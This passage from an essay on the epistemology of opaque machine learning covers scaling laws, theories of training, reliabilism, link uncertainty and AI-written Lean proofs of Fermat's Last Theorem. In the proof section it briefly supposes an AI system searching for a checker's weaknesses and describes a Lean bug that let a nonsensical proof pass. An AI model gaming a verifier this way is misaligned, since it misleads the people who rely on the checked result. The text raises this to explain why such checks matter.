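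Few people care about loss for its own sake, and a model's abilities are harder to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that performance on particular tasks closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, stops improving on others and gets worse on a few. However, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted accuracy to within three percentage points on average for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used for the fit. That is a much shorter extrapolation than Marin's, and the fit excluded runs that scored little better than guessing, where sudden improvements would be hardest to foresee.

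### The case for a mechanics of learning

Johannes Kepler described how planets move decades before Isaac Newton explained why. Scaling laws are at Kepler's stage, in the view of fourteen researchers who argue that an explanation is on its way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call the theory they expect *learning mechanics*. Mechanics is the study of how forces move objects through space. In training, the slope of the loss moves the weights through the space of possible weights. At each step, gradient descent changes every weight *w*ᵢ according to

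new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ − η × (slope of the loss with respect to *w*ᵢ)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. They offer five lines of evidence that this process obeys laws that people can discover.

**Solvable cases.** Researchers can work out exactly how some simplified networks learn. A deep linear network has no nonlinear steps, so it can compute only linear functions, but its weights still affect one another during training. In the smallest example, two weights *a* and *b* turn an input *x* into *abx*, and the data call for a multiplier *s*. If both weights start at the same small value and the steps are tiny, the product *w* = *ab* changes at the rate

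d*w*/d*t* = 2*w*(*s* − *w*)

While *w* is small, it grows at a rate proportional to *s*, so the network learns strong patterns first. Starting from 0.001, *w* gets halfway to *s* = 1 after 3.5 units of time but needs 6.2 to get halfway to *s* = 0.5. Saxe and co-workers showed in 2014 that when larger linear networks have suitable starting weights and inputs, their learning of each pattern in the data follows a separate curve of this kind. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

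The ideal gas law describes a gas well without tracking each molecule because there are so many of them. Neural networks likewise become simpler as their width, the number of neurons in a layer, goes to infinity. Researchers studying this limit found two kinds of training. In *lazy* training, each weight barely moves, but the small changes add up to a large change in the output. In *rich* training, the weights reorganise and the network learns new features. The difference also appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons lined up with the smaller network's three. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

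**Simple empirical laws.** Besides scaling laws, researchers have found a regularity in *sharpness*, which measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. In a bowl with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.02, for example, the limit is 100. When researchers trained three architectures on all the data at every step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there. It stays there because overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, but theorists cannot yet explain why it rises in realistic networks.

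Developers usually find a good learning rate by trial and error, which takes a lot of computation for large models. In the usual set-up, the best rate falls as the network gets wider. The theory of infinitely wide networks led to a different set-up, called μP, in which the best rate stays nearly the same. A developer can therefore tune the rate on a narrow network and use it for a wide one.

**Universal behaviour.** Different systems sometimes learn the same thing. For example, diffusion models, which generate pictures from random noise, produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise even when their architectures were quite different. Simon and colleagues also cite the disputed claim that representations converge across models.

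They set seven goals for the finished theory:

- **Fundamental:** it should follow from the basic description of how networks train.
- **Mathematical:** its statements should be quantitative and unambiguous.
- **Predictive:** simple, repeatable experiments should be able to confirm them.
- **Comprehensive:** one picture should cover training, internal representations and final weights, without trying to describe every detail.
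- **Intuitive:** it should be simple enough to take the mystery out of deep learning.
- **Useful:** engineers should be able to rely on it as they rely on physics.
- **Humble:** it should be explicit about where it does not apply.

Scaling laws are mathematical, useful and often predictive, but not fundamental. Nobody can reliably derive the exponents α and β from the data and the architecture, and Simon and colleagues list this among ten open problems. μP is a better sign of progress, because theorists derived it from an account of training, and practitioners then found that it saved them money.

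### Physics, biology and psychology

Learning mechanics would not replace the study of neurons and circuits. Simon and colleagues compare their project to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. A mechanics of learning uses quantities such as loss and sharpness, which can't be interpreted in terms of debt or credit history. Mechanistic interpretability can find a feature for "moved recently", but it relies mostly on human judgement and has few mathematical laws.

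The theory could help interpretability by testing assumptions that researchers take for granted, for example that features correspond to directions in a network's activations, or that only a few features matter for any one input. It could also explain why a mechanism forms during training. Biologists understand an organ better when they know how it evolved, and Simon and colleagues expect the same to be true of circuits. In return, interpretability gives theorists specific phenomena to explain. Work on induction heads has already prompted several mathematical studies of how they arise.

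### Why training is hard to understand

Stein and Raidl are much less hopeful. They define *learning opacity* as not understanding how a network's weights change during training or the phenomena this produces. They trace it to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature.

One difficulty is that a small change in the starting point can lead to a very different result. In a standard example from population biology, each generation's size follows from the last by the rule *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.51, the tenth generation is about 0.53, but starting from 0.52 it is nearly 1. For networks, Stein and Raidl emphasise the method used to draw the random starting weights. In one study they cite, a network learned to classify images with one method but failed to learn with another that differed in a single number. In another study, the choice of method changed the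 test error by up to 12%. Practitioners usually cannot foresee such effects, so they rely on trial and error.

Feedback also makes general laws hard to derive. The change in each weight depends on the slope of the loss, which depends on all the other weights, which are changing too. Stein and Raidl suggest that this is why nobody has a manageable formula for the path of the individual weights in a realistic network. Researchers therefore run experiments and generalise from the results, with the usual risks of biased designs and misused statistics.

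Networks are also sensitive to their training data, including its order. Learning requires some of this sensitivity, but in one experiment, an imperceptible change to a single training image reversed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl argue that we cannot remove these properties without changing how networks learn. They conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, and that looking for ways to reduce it, other than using interpretable methods from the start, "might be a pipe dream".

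### Complexity or opacity?

Simon and colleagues and Stein and Raidl both see complexity as the obstacle to understanding, but they seem to disagree because they use "opacity" differently. Simon and colleagues write that the central challenge is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". They use "opacity" to mean that something is hidden, and they point out that researchers can record every weight at every step. Stein and Raidl agree that researchers have full access, but they use "opacity" to mean the lack of understanding that remains, which they blame on complexity.

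They also agree that a coarser description is more promising than one that tracks every detail. Simon and colleagues don't expect to track individual weights in practical systems, and look for laws about aggregates instead. Stein and Raidl say that choosing the right level of coarse-graining, meaning how much detail to leave out, might be promising.

Their population example shows why both can be right. Predicting a distant generation requires knowing the starting value extremely precisely. Yet for almost every starting value, the population spends a third of the time below 1/4, a third between 1/4 and 3/4, and a third above 3/4. This law is exact, even though individual paths are practically unpredictable. Sensitivity to the starting point is therefore not an argument against laws about averages, such as scaling laws.

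The disagreement is about how much people will eventually understand. Stein and Raidl show that the three properties are essential to training, but this doesn't mean the resulting opacity is permanent. Theorists can already explain part of Stein and Raidl's first example. A neuron adds up inputs from *n* others, and a sum of *n* independent random terms grows in proportion to √*n*. Starting weights should therefore be proportional to 1/√*n*, or the signals will explode or die out as they pass through the layers. People once had to find good starting weights by trial and error, and this argument now replaces some of that search.

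Their third example is harder to answer. If an invisible change to one image can reverse half of a network's test predictions, a law about averages will not help anyone foresee those predictions. The only way to find out what decision a training run will produce about Dana may be to carry it out. This is consistent with the paper by Simon and colleagues, who don't promise predictions of single outputs.

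The title of Simon and colleagues' paper is also more confident than their evidence warrants. Researchers have already looked for a theory of deep learning for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that the field is now larger and has far more successful systems to study, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. These are reasons to keep trying, but they don't show that a theory of simple networks will extend to language models, which Simon and colleagues admit would be very difficult. Nguyen notes that most predictions about deep learning hold only in closely related settings, unlike the law of gravity, which applies both to objects on Earth and to the Moon's orbit. He counts scaling laws and the theory of infinitely wide networks as the main exceptions.

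### From loss to decisions

With a perfect scaling law for the lender's networks, the officer could predict next month's loss to three decimals. She would still not know how the network decides, because models that decide differently can have the same loss, just as the four different debt rules were equally accurate. Averages can also hide how a model treats particular groups. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 language models to measure how performance gaps between different kinds of text change with scale.

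The officer can learn more from laws about training dynamics, because some of them describe what a network learns as well as how well it learns. If networks learn the strongest patterns first, she can expect a network whose training was stopped early to rely on those patterns. If she also knows which patterns in the loan files are strong, she can understand something about how a whole family of networks makes decisions.

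For lazy networks, theorists have gone further and derived the form of the decision rule itself. If such a network trains with small steps to minimise its squared error, and its output starts at zero, its final output for an applicant *x* is

*f*(*x*) = *c*₁*K*(*x*, *x*₁) + … + *c*ₙ*K*(*x*, *x*ₙ)

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the past borrowers, and *K* measures how similar two applicants are. They are similar if the same small changes to the starting weights would move the network's output for both in the same direction. The architecture and the starting weights determine *K* before training begins, and the data determine the coefficients *c*. The network scores a new applicant by her resemblance to each past borrower. Someone who understands this grasps the general logic of every network in the class, including those nobody has trained yet, so the class is epistemically transparent to her. She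 would still need a computer to work out Dana's score from 10,000 past borrowers.

A general law can tell us how a class of systems decides, but only if it describes the rule that training produces. Scaling laws do not describe that rule. The result for lazy networks does, but the networks people find most useful learn new features as they train, which changes what counts as similar. Theorists have begun to explain these networks too. Simon and colleagues report that a theory that assumes a preference for local patterns accurately predicts aspects of diffusion models' behaviour. They know of no general theory that covers both how networks learn new features and what functions they end up computing, and finding a solvable model that covers both is the first of their open problems.

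## Can the outputs of a system that nobody understands count as knowledge?

The lender will probably use next month's network even if nobody can explain how it decides. Suppose the network predicts that an applicant will repay, the loan officer believes it, and the applicant does repay. The officer's belief was true, but she may only have been lucky. Most philosophers agree that knowledge requires at least justified true belief, as Bai notes in *The Epistemology of Machine Learning* (2022). The debate about opaque systems mainly concerns what could justify such a belief when no one can follow how the system reached its output.

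One answer is that the justification has to come from inside the system. As Durán (2026) describes this view in *Beyond Transparency*, the officer needs to see how the algorithm arrived at the output and have reasons to think it really got there that way. She can meet this standard with the short tree, but not with the network. Scientists could not meet it for most computer simulations either.

### Reliability in place of inspection

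Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, drop the requirement that someone understand the system. They start from reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs and not false ones. In *computational reliabilism*, the process is a reliable computer simulation or, in Durán's later work, a machine learning system.

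Goldman explains the value of reliability with an espresso machine. A bad machine can make a good cup by luck, and that cup may taste the same as one from a good machine. But if a reliable machine made the cup and stays in the kitchen, the next cup will probably be good too. Similarly, when a reliable network makes a correct prediction, the officer can expect it to be right about similar applicants, which she couldn't expect from a lucky guess.

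Durán uses "reliability" to mean a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not they have come up yet. A good score on past cases is only evidence of this propensity. He lists other evidence, which he calls reliability indicators. Some are technical, such as how the developers collected the data and handled errors. Others are scientific, such as whether the system builds on established theories and expert knowledge. The rest are social, such as whether other researchers have challenged the outputs and tried to replicate them.

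His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical papers and databases. Researchers used it in 2020 to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists objected that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses. The researchers largely accepted this concern for patients with weak immune systems, and further laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug. This debate about the drug, rather than the software, changed how far people were justified in relying on the output. However, BenevolentAI displayed the relationships between genes, diseases and drugs that favoured baricitinib, so the case is not a clean test of whether we can do without transparency.

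Another indicator is agreement between models built in different ways. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing travel between populations. If two models this different give the same result, that result is less likely to come from a mistake in one of them. Agreement between retrained copies of a network is much weaker evidence, because the copies learn from the same data. The four debt rules agree on 98% of applicants, but each is still wrong on 10% of all applicants.

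The tests could themselves be unreliable. A simulation that depends on random numbers can go wrong if the program that generates them is flawed. On Goldman's theory, a person's methods must be reliable, but she does not have to show that they are. Durán and Formanek think a scientist who relies on a particular test should also be able to give reasons for trusting it. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. In lending, part of the chain ends with whether borrowers repaid, which anyone with access to the accounts can check.

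### Instruments and experts

People already rely on many things they do not understand. Durán compares an algorithm to a microscope, which people trust because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users know how to observe with it, and other scientists can dispute the users' reports. A biologist can use a microscope without knowing much optics. But other people do know the optics and can use them to predict when the image will be distorted. Nobody has a comparable theory of the lender's network. The comparison shows that an individual user can do without understanding, but it is less helpful for a system that nobody understands.

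Experts are a closer comparison. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease without being able to explain how, and her patients trust her because of her training, her record and her colleagues' opinion of her. They also know roughly how human abilities extend to new cases. Someone who can recognise a chair can usually recognise one that has fallen over. Networks are less predictable. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, cite image classifiers that became highly inaccurate when familiar objects appeared in unusual places or poses. A network's good record on ordinary cases is therefore weaker evidence that it will handle slightly odd ones than a doctor's record would be.

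### What a track record covers

Suppose the lender tests the network on 1,000 independent cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the lender can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. The lender can draw this conclusion without knowing anything about the network's weights, but it applies only to the population the 1,000 cases came from.

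Even within that population, the errors may not be evenly spread. Suppose 2% of applicants have recently arrived from abroad. A random test of 1,000 cases will include about 20 of them, and getting all 20 right would only show that the error rate for new arrivals is below about 14%. To lower that limit to 0.3%, the lender would need 1,000 new arrivals without an error, which would mean testing about 50,000 random applicants.

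High overall accuracy can hide much lower accuracy for a small group. Suppose another network errs on 30% of new arrivals from abroad but only 0.4% of other applicants. Out of 10,000 applicants, it makes about 39 errors on the 9,800 who are not new arrivals and 60 on the 200 who are. The network is 99% accurate overall, but new arrivals, who are 2% of applicants, receive about three-fifths of the errors. If their share of applicants grows, overall accuracy falls even though the network stays the same.

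| New arrivals among applicants | Errors per 10,000 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99 | 99.0% |
| 10% | 336 | 96.6% |
| 20% | 632 | 93.7% |

Counting errors also doesn't measure how serious they are. Durán credits Humphreys with pointing out that a few errors can be statistically insignificant and still do great harm.

According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), reliability gives a person *defeasible* reasons to use an output, meaning reasons that further information can override. If the officer knows that the network errs on 30% of new arrivals, she should stop relying on the 99% figure when a new arrival applies. But she can only do this if somebody has measured the error rate for new arrivals separately, and every applicant belongs to many groups. An applicant may be a new arrival, a nurse and under 25, and the network's record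 may differ for each group. The more closely a group is defined to match her, the fewer past cases it contains, and a group that contains only her has none.

This also makes it harder to decide whom to believe when a person and a system disagree. One proposal is to defer to whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that reliability can be assessed at many levels, and that the answer can depend on the level chosen. If the officer is right about 97% of all applicants and 90% of new arrivals, the network is better overall but she is better on new arrivals. Here the narrower comparison should obviously settle whom to believe about a new arrival, but this would be much less obvious if the narrower group had only five past cases.

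Buijsman and Durán concede that computational reliabilism does not specify how to combine the indicators, or for what range of cases a model counts as reliable. They discuss a neural network that replaced part of a climate model. It was very accurate in tests but failed when sea-surface temperatures were more than 4 kelvin higher, outside the range of its training data. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh blames this on the network's failure to represent the physical processes involved. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has done much better on new cases, partly because scientists had already catalogued nearly all the basic structures. We can know that a catalogue is nearly complete without understanding the network trained on it, so we can sometimes use knowledge of the world to judge how far a model's record of success extends when knowledge of the model isn't enough.

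One of Durán's examples is a network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from their faces. They used over 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people without convictions, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that the 95% accuracy still doesn't justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because the system has no connection with what researchers know about crime.

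The network's test record gives another reason for doubt. About 40% of the people in the photographs were wanted or convicted. Suppose someone instead applies the network to 10,000 people, of whom 1% are criminals, and it misclassifies 5% of the criminals and 5% of everyone else. It will correctly flag 95 of the 100 criminals and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900 people, so only about 16% of those it flags will be criminals, even if it works as well as it did in the test. A reliabilist can therefore reject the output without inspecting the network or appealing to criminology.

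### Artefacts and the loss of control

Some critics think that users need transparency because a system can score well by exploiting an artefact, a feature of the data unrelated to what the system is supposed to detect. Suppose a hospital scans 95% of its cancer patients, but only 5% of its other patients, on a machine that prints a small mark in the corner of the image. A network that classifies images only by the mark will be right 95% of the time, however many new images from that hospital it is tested on. At a hospital that uses one machine for all its patients, the network will give every patient the same answer.

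Anyone who could see that the network relied on the corner of the image would spot the problem immediately. A test at the second hospital would also reveal it, but only if someone thought to run one. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, doubts that explanations can be trusted here. He compares them to translations from a language that nobody can read, since we can't check them against the original. This objection goes too far in the case of the mark in the corner, because a doctor can erase the mark and run the network again, just as an engineer can change the application numbers. The explanation only has to suggest the test, since the justification comes from the test's result.

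Humphreys had a broader worry, which the philosopher Emanuele Ratti examines in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. Ratti says scientists have epistemic control over a tool to the degree that it meets two conditions. *Tracking* requires the tool's behaviour to conform to standards the scientists accept, and *tracing* requires at least some of them to be able to understand how it produced its result. The polymerase chain reaction, a standard method of copying DNA, meets both conditions because biologists can compare each step with current benchmarks and explain how the steps led to the outcome. Humphreys argued that neural networks build their own representations of the world, which may not correspond to any human concept. If scientists cannot translate these into their own terms, they can no longer judge the network by their own standards, and people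 are no longer central to science.

Ratti replies that how much control scientists lose depends on what they want to do. To explain how a cancer develops, biologists would have to match the parts of a model to genes and biological processes, which they can't do with a large network. To sort tumours into types, they only have to compare the network's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. This is a good reply where such measurements exist, but scientists still lack control over outputs they have no other way to check.

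He also points out that opacity affects only one part of a machine learning system. People choose the problem, the data and the measure of success. They decide, for instance, whether it is worse to miss a tumour or to raise a false alarm, and they can defend such decisions by the standards of their field. This gives them real control, but the hospital's researchers could have made all these choices sensibly and still have trained a network that relied on the mark in the corner and ignored the tumours.

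Ratti thinks control is only partial, because tools also influence what scientists try to achieve. Molecular biologists have traditionally looked for mechanisms. Since networks are good at classification but bad at showing mechanisms, biologists who use them may come to value classification more. Nobody would notice this change from the accuracy of the outputs, which might be excellent.

John Symons and Ramón Alvarado take a stricter view of what scientists may believe. Buijsman and Durán report that the pair want trust in simulations to rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory. Durán counts all three among his indicators, so he and the pair disagree mostly about whether a system can be trusted without one of them. If a network has no basis in theory but has passed thousands of well-designed tests, Durán would also want its outputs to fit with established knowledge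 before accepting them as science. A lender has less reason to insist on this if it only wants to know who will repay and its applicants are like those in its tests.

### Outputs that people can check

A person who can check an output doesn't have to rely on the system that produced it. Robbins distinguishes outputs that people can verify independently from those they can't. If a network classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can show whether the classification is right. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move so unusual that a human had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it, and the rest of the game showed that the move was good. By contrast, if a hiring program picks someone as the best candidate for a job, her success doesn't prove the program right, because another candidate might have done better.

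Robbins puts the outputs of generative AI in the second group, because a text can succeed in many ways that have nothing to do with being correct. But generative AI has also produced one of the most thoroughly checked outputs there is. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running a Claude model wrote the proof in 11 days in the programming language Lean. The proof has 13 million lines, and someone reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need over twelve years to finish it.

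Nobody has to read the whole proof, because Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People also don't need to understand the agents, and the agents don't even need to be reliable. Suppose the agents are right in only one attempt out of a hundred, and the checker accepts one in a million of the wrong proofs. Only about one in 10,000 of the proofs it accepts will be wrong. The justification comes from the checker, which people designed and can study, and the opaque system only has to supply proofs for it to check.

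*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second experiment, in which 1,000 agents produced a proof one-seventh as long as the first in 28.7 hours. This time no researcher directed them, and they did not use the specialised platform that had organised the earlier work. They received a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first proof, so the second proof is not fully independent of the first. A reader has the same grounds for believing either proof, although the agents worked in quite different ways.

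The checker can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a nonsensical proof of a few lines. When asked for one byte of text at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code gave the whole text. This made it possible to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The bug was outside the kernel, the core of Lean that checks the logic, and Lean's developers have fixed it. A user could also have caught the trick by asking Lean to list the proof's assumptions, which included one that amounts to trusting the compiler. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

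Bugs like this matter more when an AI system writes the proof. Even if a checker misses only one ordinary mistake in a million, it may fail more often against a system that searches for its weaknesses. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was leading a project to formalise the same theorem, therefore looked for cheating. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool. He also had an agent pick out everything that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the roughly 100 lines it found, which were harmless. A flawless proof may also prove a slightly different statement from the intended one, so Anthropic used a program to confirm that the theorem matched the version in Lean's standard mathematical library.

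The result is knowledge by almost any standard, but a person can know from it that the theorem is true without knowing why. Mathematicians already had most of this knowledge. Buzzard put the chance that Andrew Wiles's original proof was correct at 99.9%, and most people who believe the theorem have always relied on experts like him. Experts can be wrong for a while. In 1993, Wiles presented a version with a serious gap, which a reviewer found only after two months of checking.

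People cannot check a hurricane forecast when they need it, but they can soon afterwards. If an AI model predicts where a storm will be in three days, observers can wait three days and measure how far off the prediction was. The forecast has no effect on the storm, so the comparison is fair. Forecasters can also score several models on the same storms, which prevents one from looking better because it had easier cases.

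Even in storm forecasting, forecasters can easily overestimate how much evidence they have. A model that issues a forecast every six hours makes 40 forecasts during a ten-day storm and 1,000 during 25 such storms. Suppose none of them is off by more than some acceptable distance. If the 1,000 forecasts were independent, the failure rate would be below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But forecasts for the same storm tend to fail together. If they always failed together, the forecasters would have only 25 independent trials, and the limit would be about 11%. They would also have learned little about any kind of storm that was not among the 25.

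### Predictions that change the outcome

A doctor can't score a prediction by comparing it with the outcome if she acts on it. Suppose a network gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of dying, and 40 of them would die with ordinary care. The doctors give all 100 intensive treatment, and only 10 die. Anyone who compares the predictions with the deaths will conclude that the network exaggerated the risk fourfold, although it was right about what would have happened with ordinary care. Conversely, if the network wrongly gives a patient no chance of survival and the doctors stop treating him, he will die and the prediction will look correct.

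A hospital can avoid this by running the network for some months without showing its predictions to the doctors. The hospital will then learn how well the network predicts deaths under ordinary care, but not what happens once the doctors start to use the predictions. To find out whether using them helps, the hospital can show them for a randomly chosen half of the patients and compare the death rates of the two halves. This is often what the hospital most wants to know, but the result depends on the doctors as well as the network. An accurate network could make no difference, for example because the doctors already knew who was most ill.

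Retraining on the new outcomes would make matters worse, because the network would learn that patients like the 100 rarely die and might stop flagging them. The pneumonia model rated asthmatics as low-risk for the same reason. Durán uses that case to show that a statistically accurate system can still be unreliable for its users, because doctors tend to assume that a predicted risk refers to the same standard of care for everyone.

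The lender has a similar problem, because it sees repayments only from people it lends to. The network could be wrong about most of the people it rejects and still have an excellent record on those it accepts. Inspecting the network would not show how often it is wrong about the people it rejects, but the lender could find out by approving a small random sample of them and recording who repays. It would lose money on some of these loans.

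## Can an opaque model explain the world it was trained on?

After enough tests of this kind, the lender might know that its network is right about almost everybody, but still not know why some people repay and others don't. The lender can do business without knowing, but an economist who studies debt wants the reason. She may hope to learn it from the network, since whatever the network learned from the files is related to repayment. She would have to use a model that nobody understands to understand borrowers, which is different from understanding the model itself.

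### Link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that an opaque model can explain the world it was trained on. She thinks the main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about, and that opacity matters much less.

She starts with a model that anyone can run with coins on a checkerboard. Thomas Schelling used it to study whether neighbourhoods could become segregated just because people like to have some neighbours of their own race. Two types of coin stand for two groups, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if three are of its own type and moves if only two are. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where it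 is outnumbered.

Schelling's model gives a *how-possibly* explanation, which describes a mechanism that could produce segregation. A *how-actually* explanation describes the mechanism that did produce it. The whole model is easy to understand, but for many years nobody tested whether the preferences it assumes really drive people's moves, and the studies that eventually did found only limited support. Testing this required evidence about people, which researchers could not have obtained by tracing the path of every coin in the model.

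Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Its link uncertainty is low because doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. They can use the network to explain to a patient why a mole needs a biopsy, at least if the patient is white, since most of the training photographs showed white skin.

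The second network, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people and predicts which of 78 conditions a patient will develop. It does well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, but surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspect this is because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is only weak evidence of illness. If so, the network's predictions depend partly on which tests doctors choose to order. It can suggest correlations worth testing in a clinical trial, but it can't yet explain why people fall ill.

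The third network predicts from photographs whether someone is gay or straight. Given five pictures each of a gay and a straight person, it told them apart 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they noted that the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating-site pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth. Link uncertainty is so high here that we can learn nothing from the network about the origins of sexual orientation.

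### Does opacity matter after all?

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that these cases show that the link matters, but not that opacity is harmless. We can ignore the paths of Schelling's coins because we know the rule they all follow, but nobody knows the rule that a large network has learned. Sullivan also compares our ignorance of a network's details to not knowing how a computer calculates a factorial, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. But anyone who uses a factorial knows exactly which function the computer should calculate. A network that reads handwritten digits from black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels could receive any of 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible images, and nobody can write down a rule for which of them show a 7.

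If we don't know what a network relies on, it may be right for the wrong reasons, in which case it can't give us a how-actually explanation. Sullivan could answer that this is a form of link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart respond that learning which features a network uses and how it combines them is learning about the network itself. Link uncertainty and ignorance about the network overlap, so reducing one usually reduces the other.

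Sullivan's own third case supports them. Knowing that the network used grooming cues helped people see that the link to hormones was broken. If the network had been completely opaque, its accuracy would have looked like much better evidence for the theory.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because much of it is about what counts as understanding. Räz and Beisbart accept that an opaque network can suggest hypotheses and give us *objectual understanding*, a grasp of how things in some domain are connected, even if only statistically. They deny that it can explain why something happens, which in their view requires something close to the real mechanism. Sullivan has since moved further from the idea that a model must resemble its target. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares machine learning models to highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without resembling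 their targets. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, prefers to treat machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe how something behaves without representing what causes the behaviour.

### A perfect model with a perfect explanation

Suppose that both problems went away, so that the network never made a mistake and the economist had a flawless explanation of how it works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that she would still not know how repayment works. They set out the inference as a chain:

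phenomenon *f* ← model *h* ← explanation *g*

We check reliability by comparing the outputs of *h* with the outcomes of *f*, and faithfulness by comparing *g* with *h*. Neither check compares the inner workings of *h* with those of *f*, so even good results on both can't show whether *h* and *f* work in the same way.

Oh and Jin develop the argument through three cases. The first is a real case similar to the mark in the corner of the hospital's scans. Networks that learned to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that show which side of the image is left. Researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between images. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the networks lost about half of their performance at new hospitals. The explanations were faithful, but they showed the reliance on markers in the same way as the reliance on cloudy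 patches in the lungs. People could tell which was spurious only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

In the second case, the misleading feature is present everywhere. Suppose that staff at every hospital position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that relies on position will pass every test, so testing it at more hospitals won't expose the problem. Researchers would have to break the pattern deliberately, for instance by finding or setting up a ward where everyone is positioned the same way. A faithful explanation would show that the network relies on position, but someone would still have to know that position isn't part of the disease.

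The third case has no misleading feature. To adapt it to lending, suppose people repay exactly when they meet at least two of the lender's three criteria. One network counts the criteria each person meets and approves if the total is at least two. Another checks each pair of criteria and approves if both criteria in any pair are met. Both predict repayment correctly for everyone, and the economist has a perfect explanation of each. She might conclude from the first that borrowers have a single financial reserve to which each criterion adds, and from the second that each pair protects borrowers in its own way. The networks' accuracy gives her no reason to prefer either theory. If she has only one of the networks and it happens to match the world, her belief will be true only by luck, so it won't be knowledge.

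Real models can also reach the right answer without following the process found in nature. AlphaFold has learned the results of protein folding but not how proteins fold. Buijsman and Durán cite biologists who point out that it can accurately predict the shape of a single haemoglobin chain, although in nature the chain never takes that shape without a molecule called haem, and AlphaFold 2 has no information about haem.

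The argument works best for claims about mechanisms. Oh and Jin also apply it to claims about what would happen if something changed, where it needs a qualification. If a network is right about every possible borrower, including people whose debts someone has just paid off, the economist can use it to work out what paying off debts would do. But the lender's files contain no experiment in which debts were paid off this way, so she would need new evidence that the network is right about these people.

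That evidence has to come from outside the chain. Oh and Jin list as sources independent theory about the phenomenon, evidence from similar systems whose structure is known, mechanisms that already have empirical support, and experiments on the phenomenon itself. The economist could give a cash grant to a random half of the borrowers who meet only one criterion. If repayment depends on a single reserve, a large enough grant should make up for the missing criterion, whichever criterion the borrower already meets. If it depends on particular pairs, the grant might help some borrowers and not others.

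She could also build her knowledge of causes into the network's architecture. A faithful explanation of the network might then describe the world correctly, but only because she had put that structure there. At finer levels of detail than she specified, the network could still work quite differently from the borrowers.

Oh and Jin argue that even a how-possibly explanation needs some outside support, because otherwise researchers cannot tell a real clue from an artefact of the data. They require little, accepting an idea as a candidate if researchers can test it against the phenomenon.

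### Do circuits do any better?

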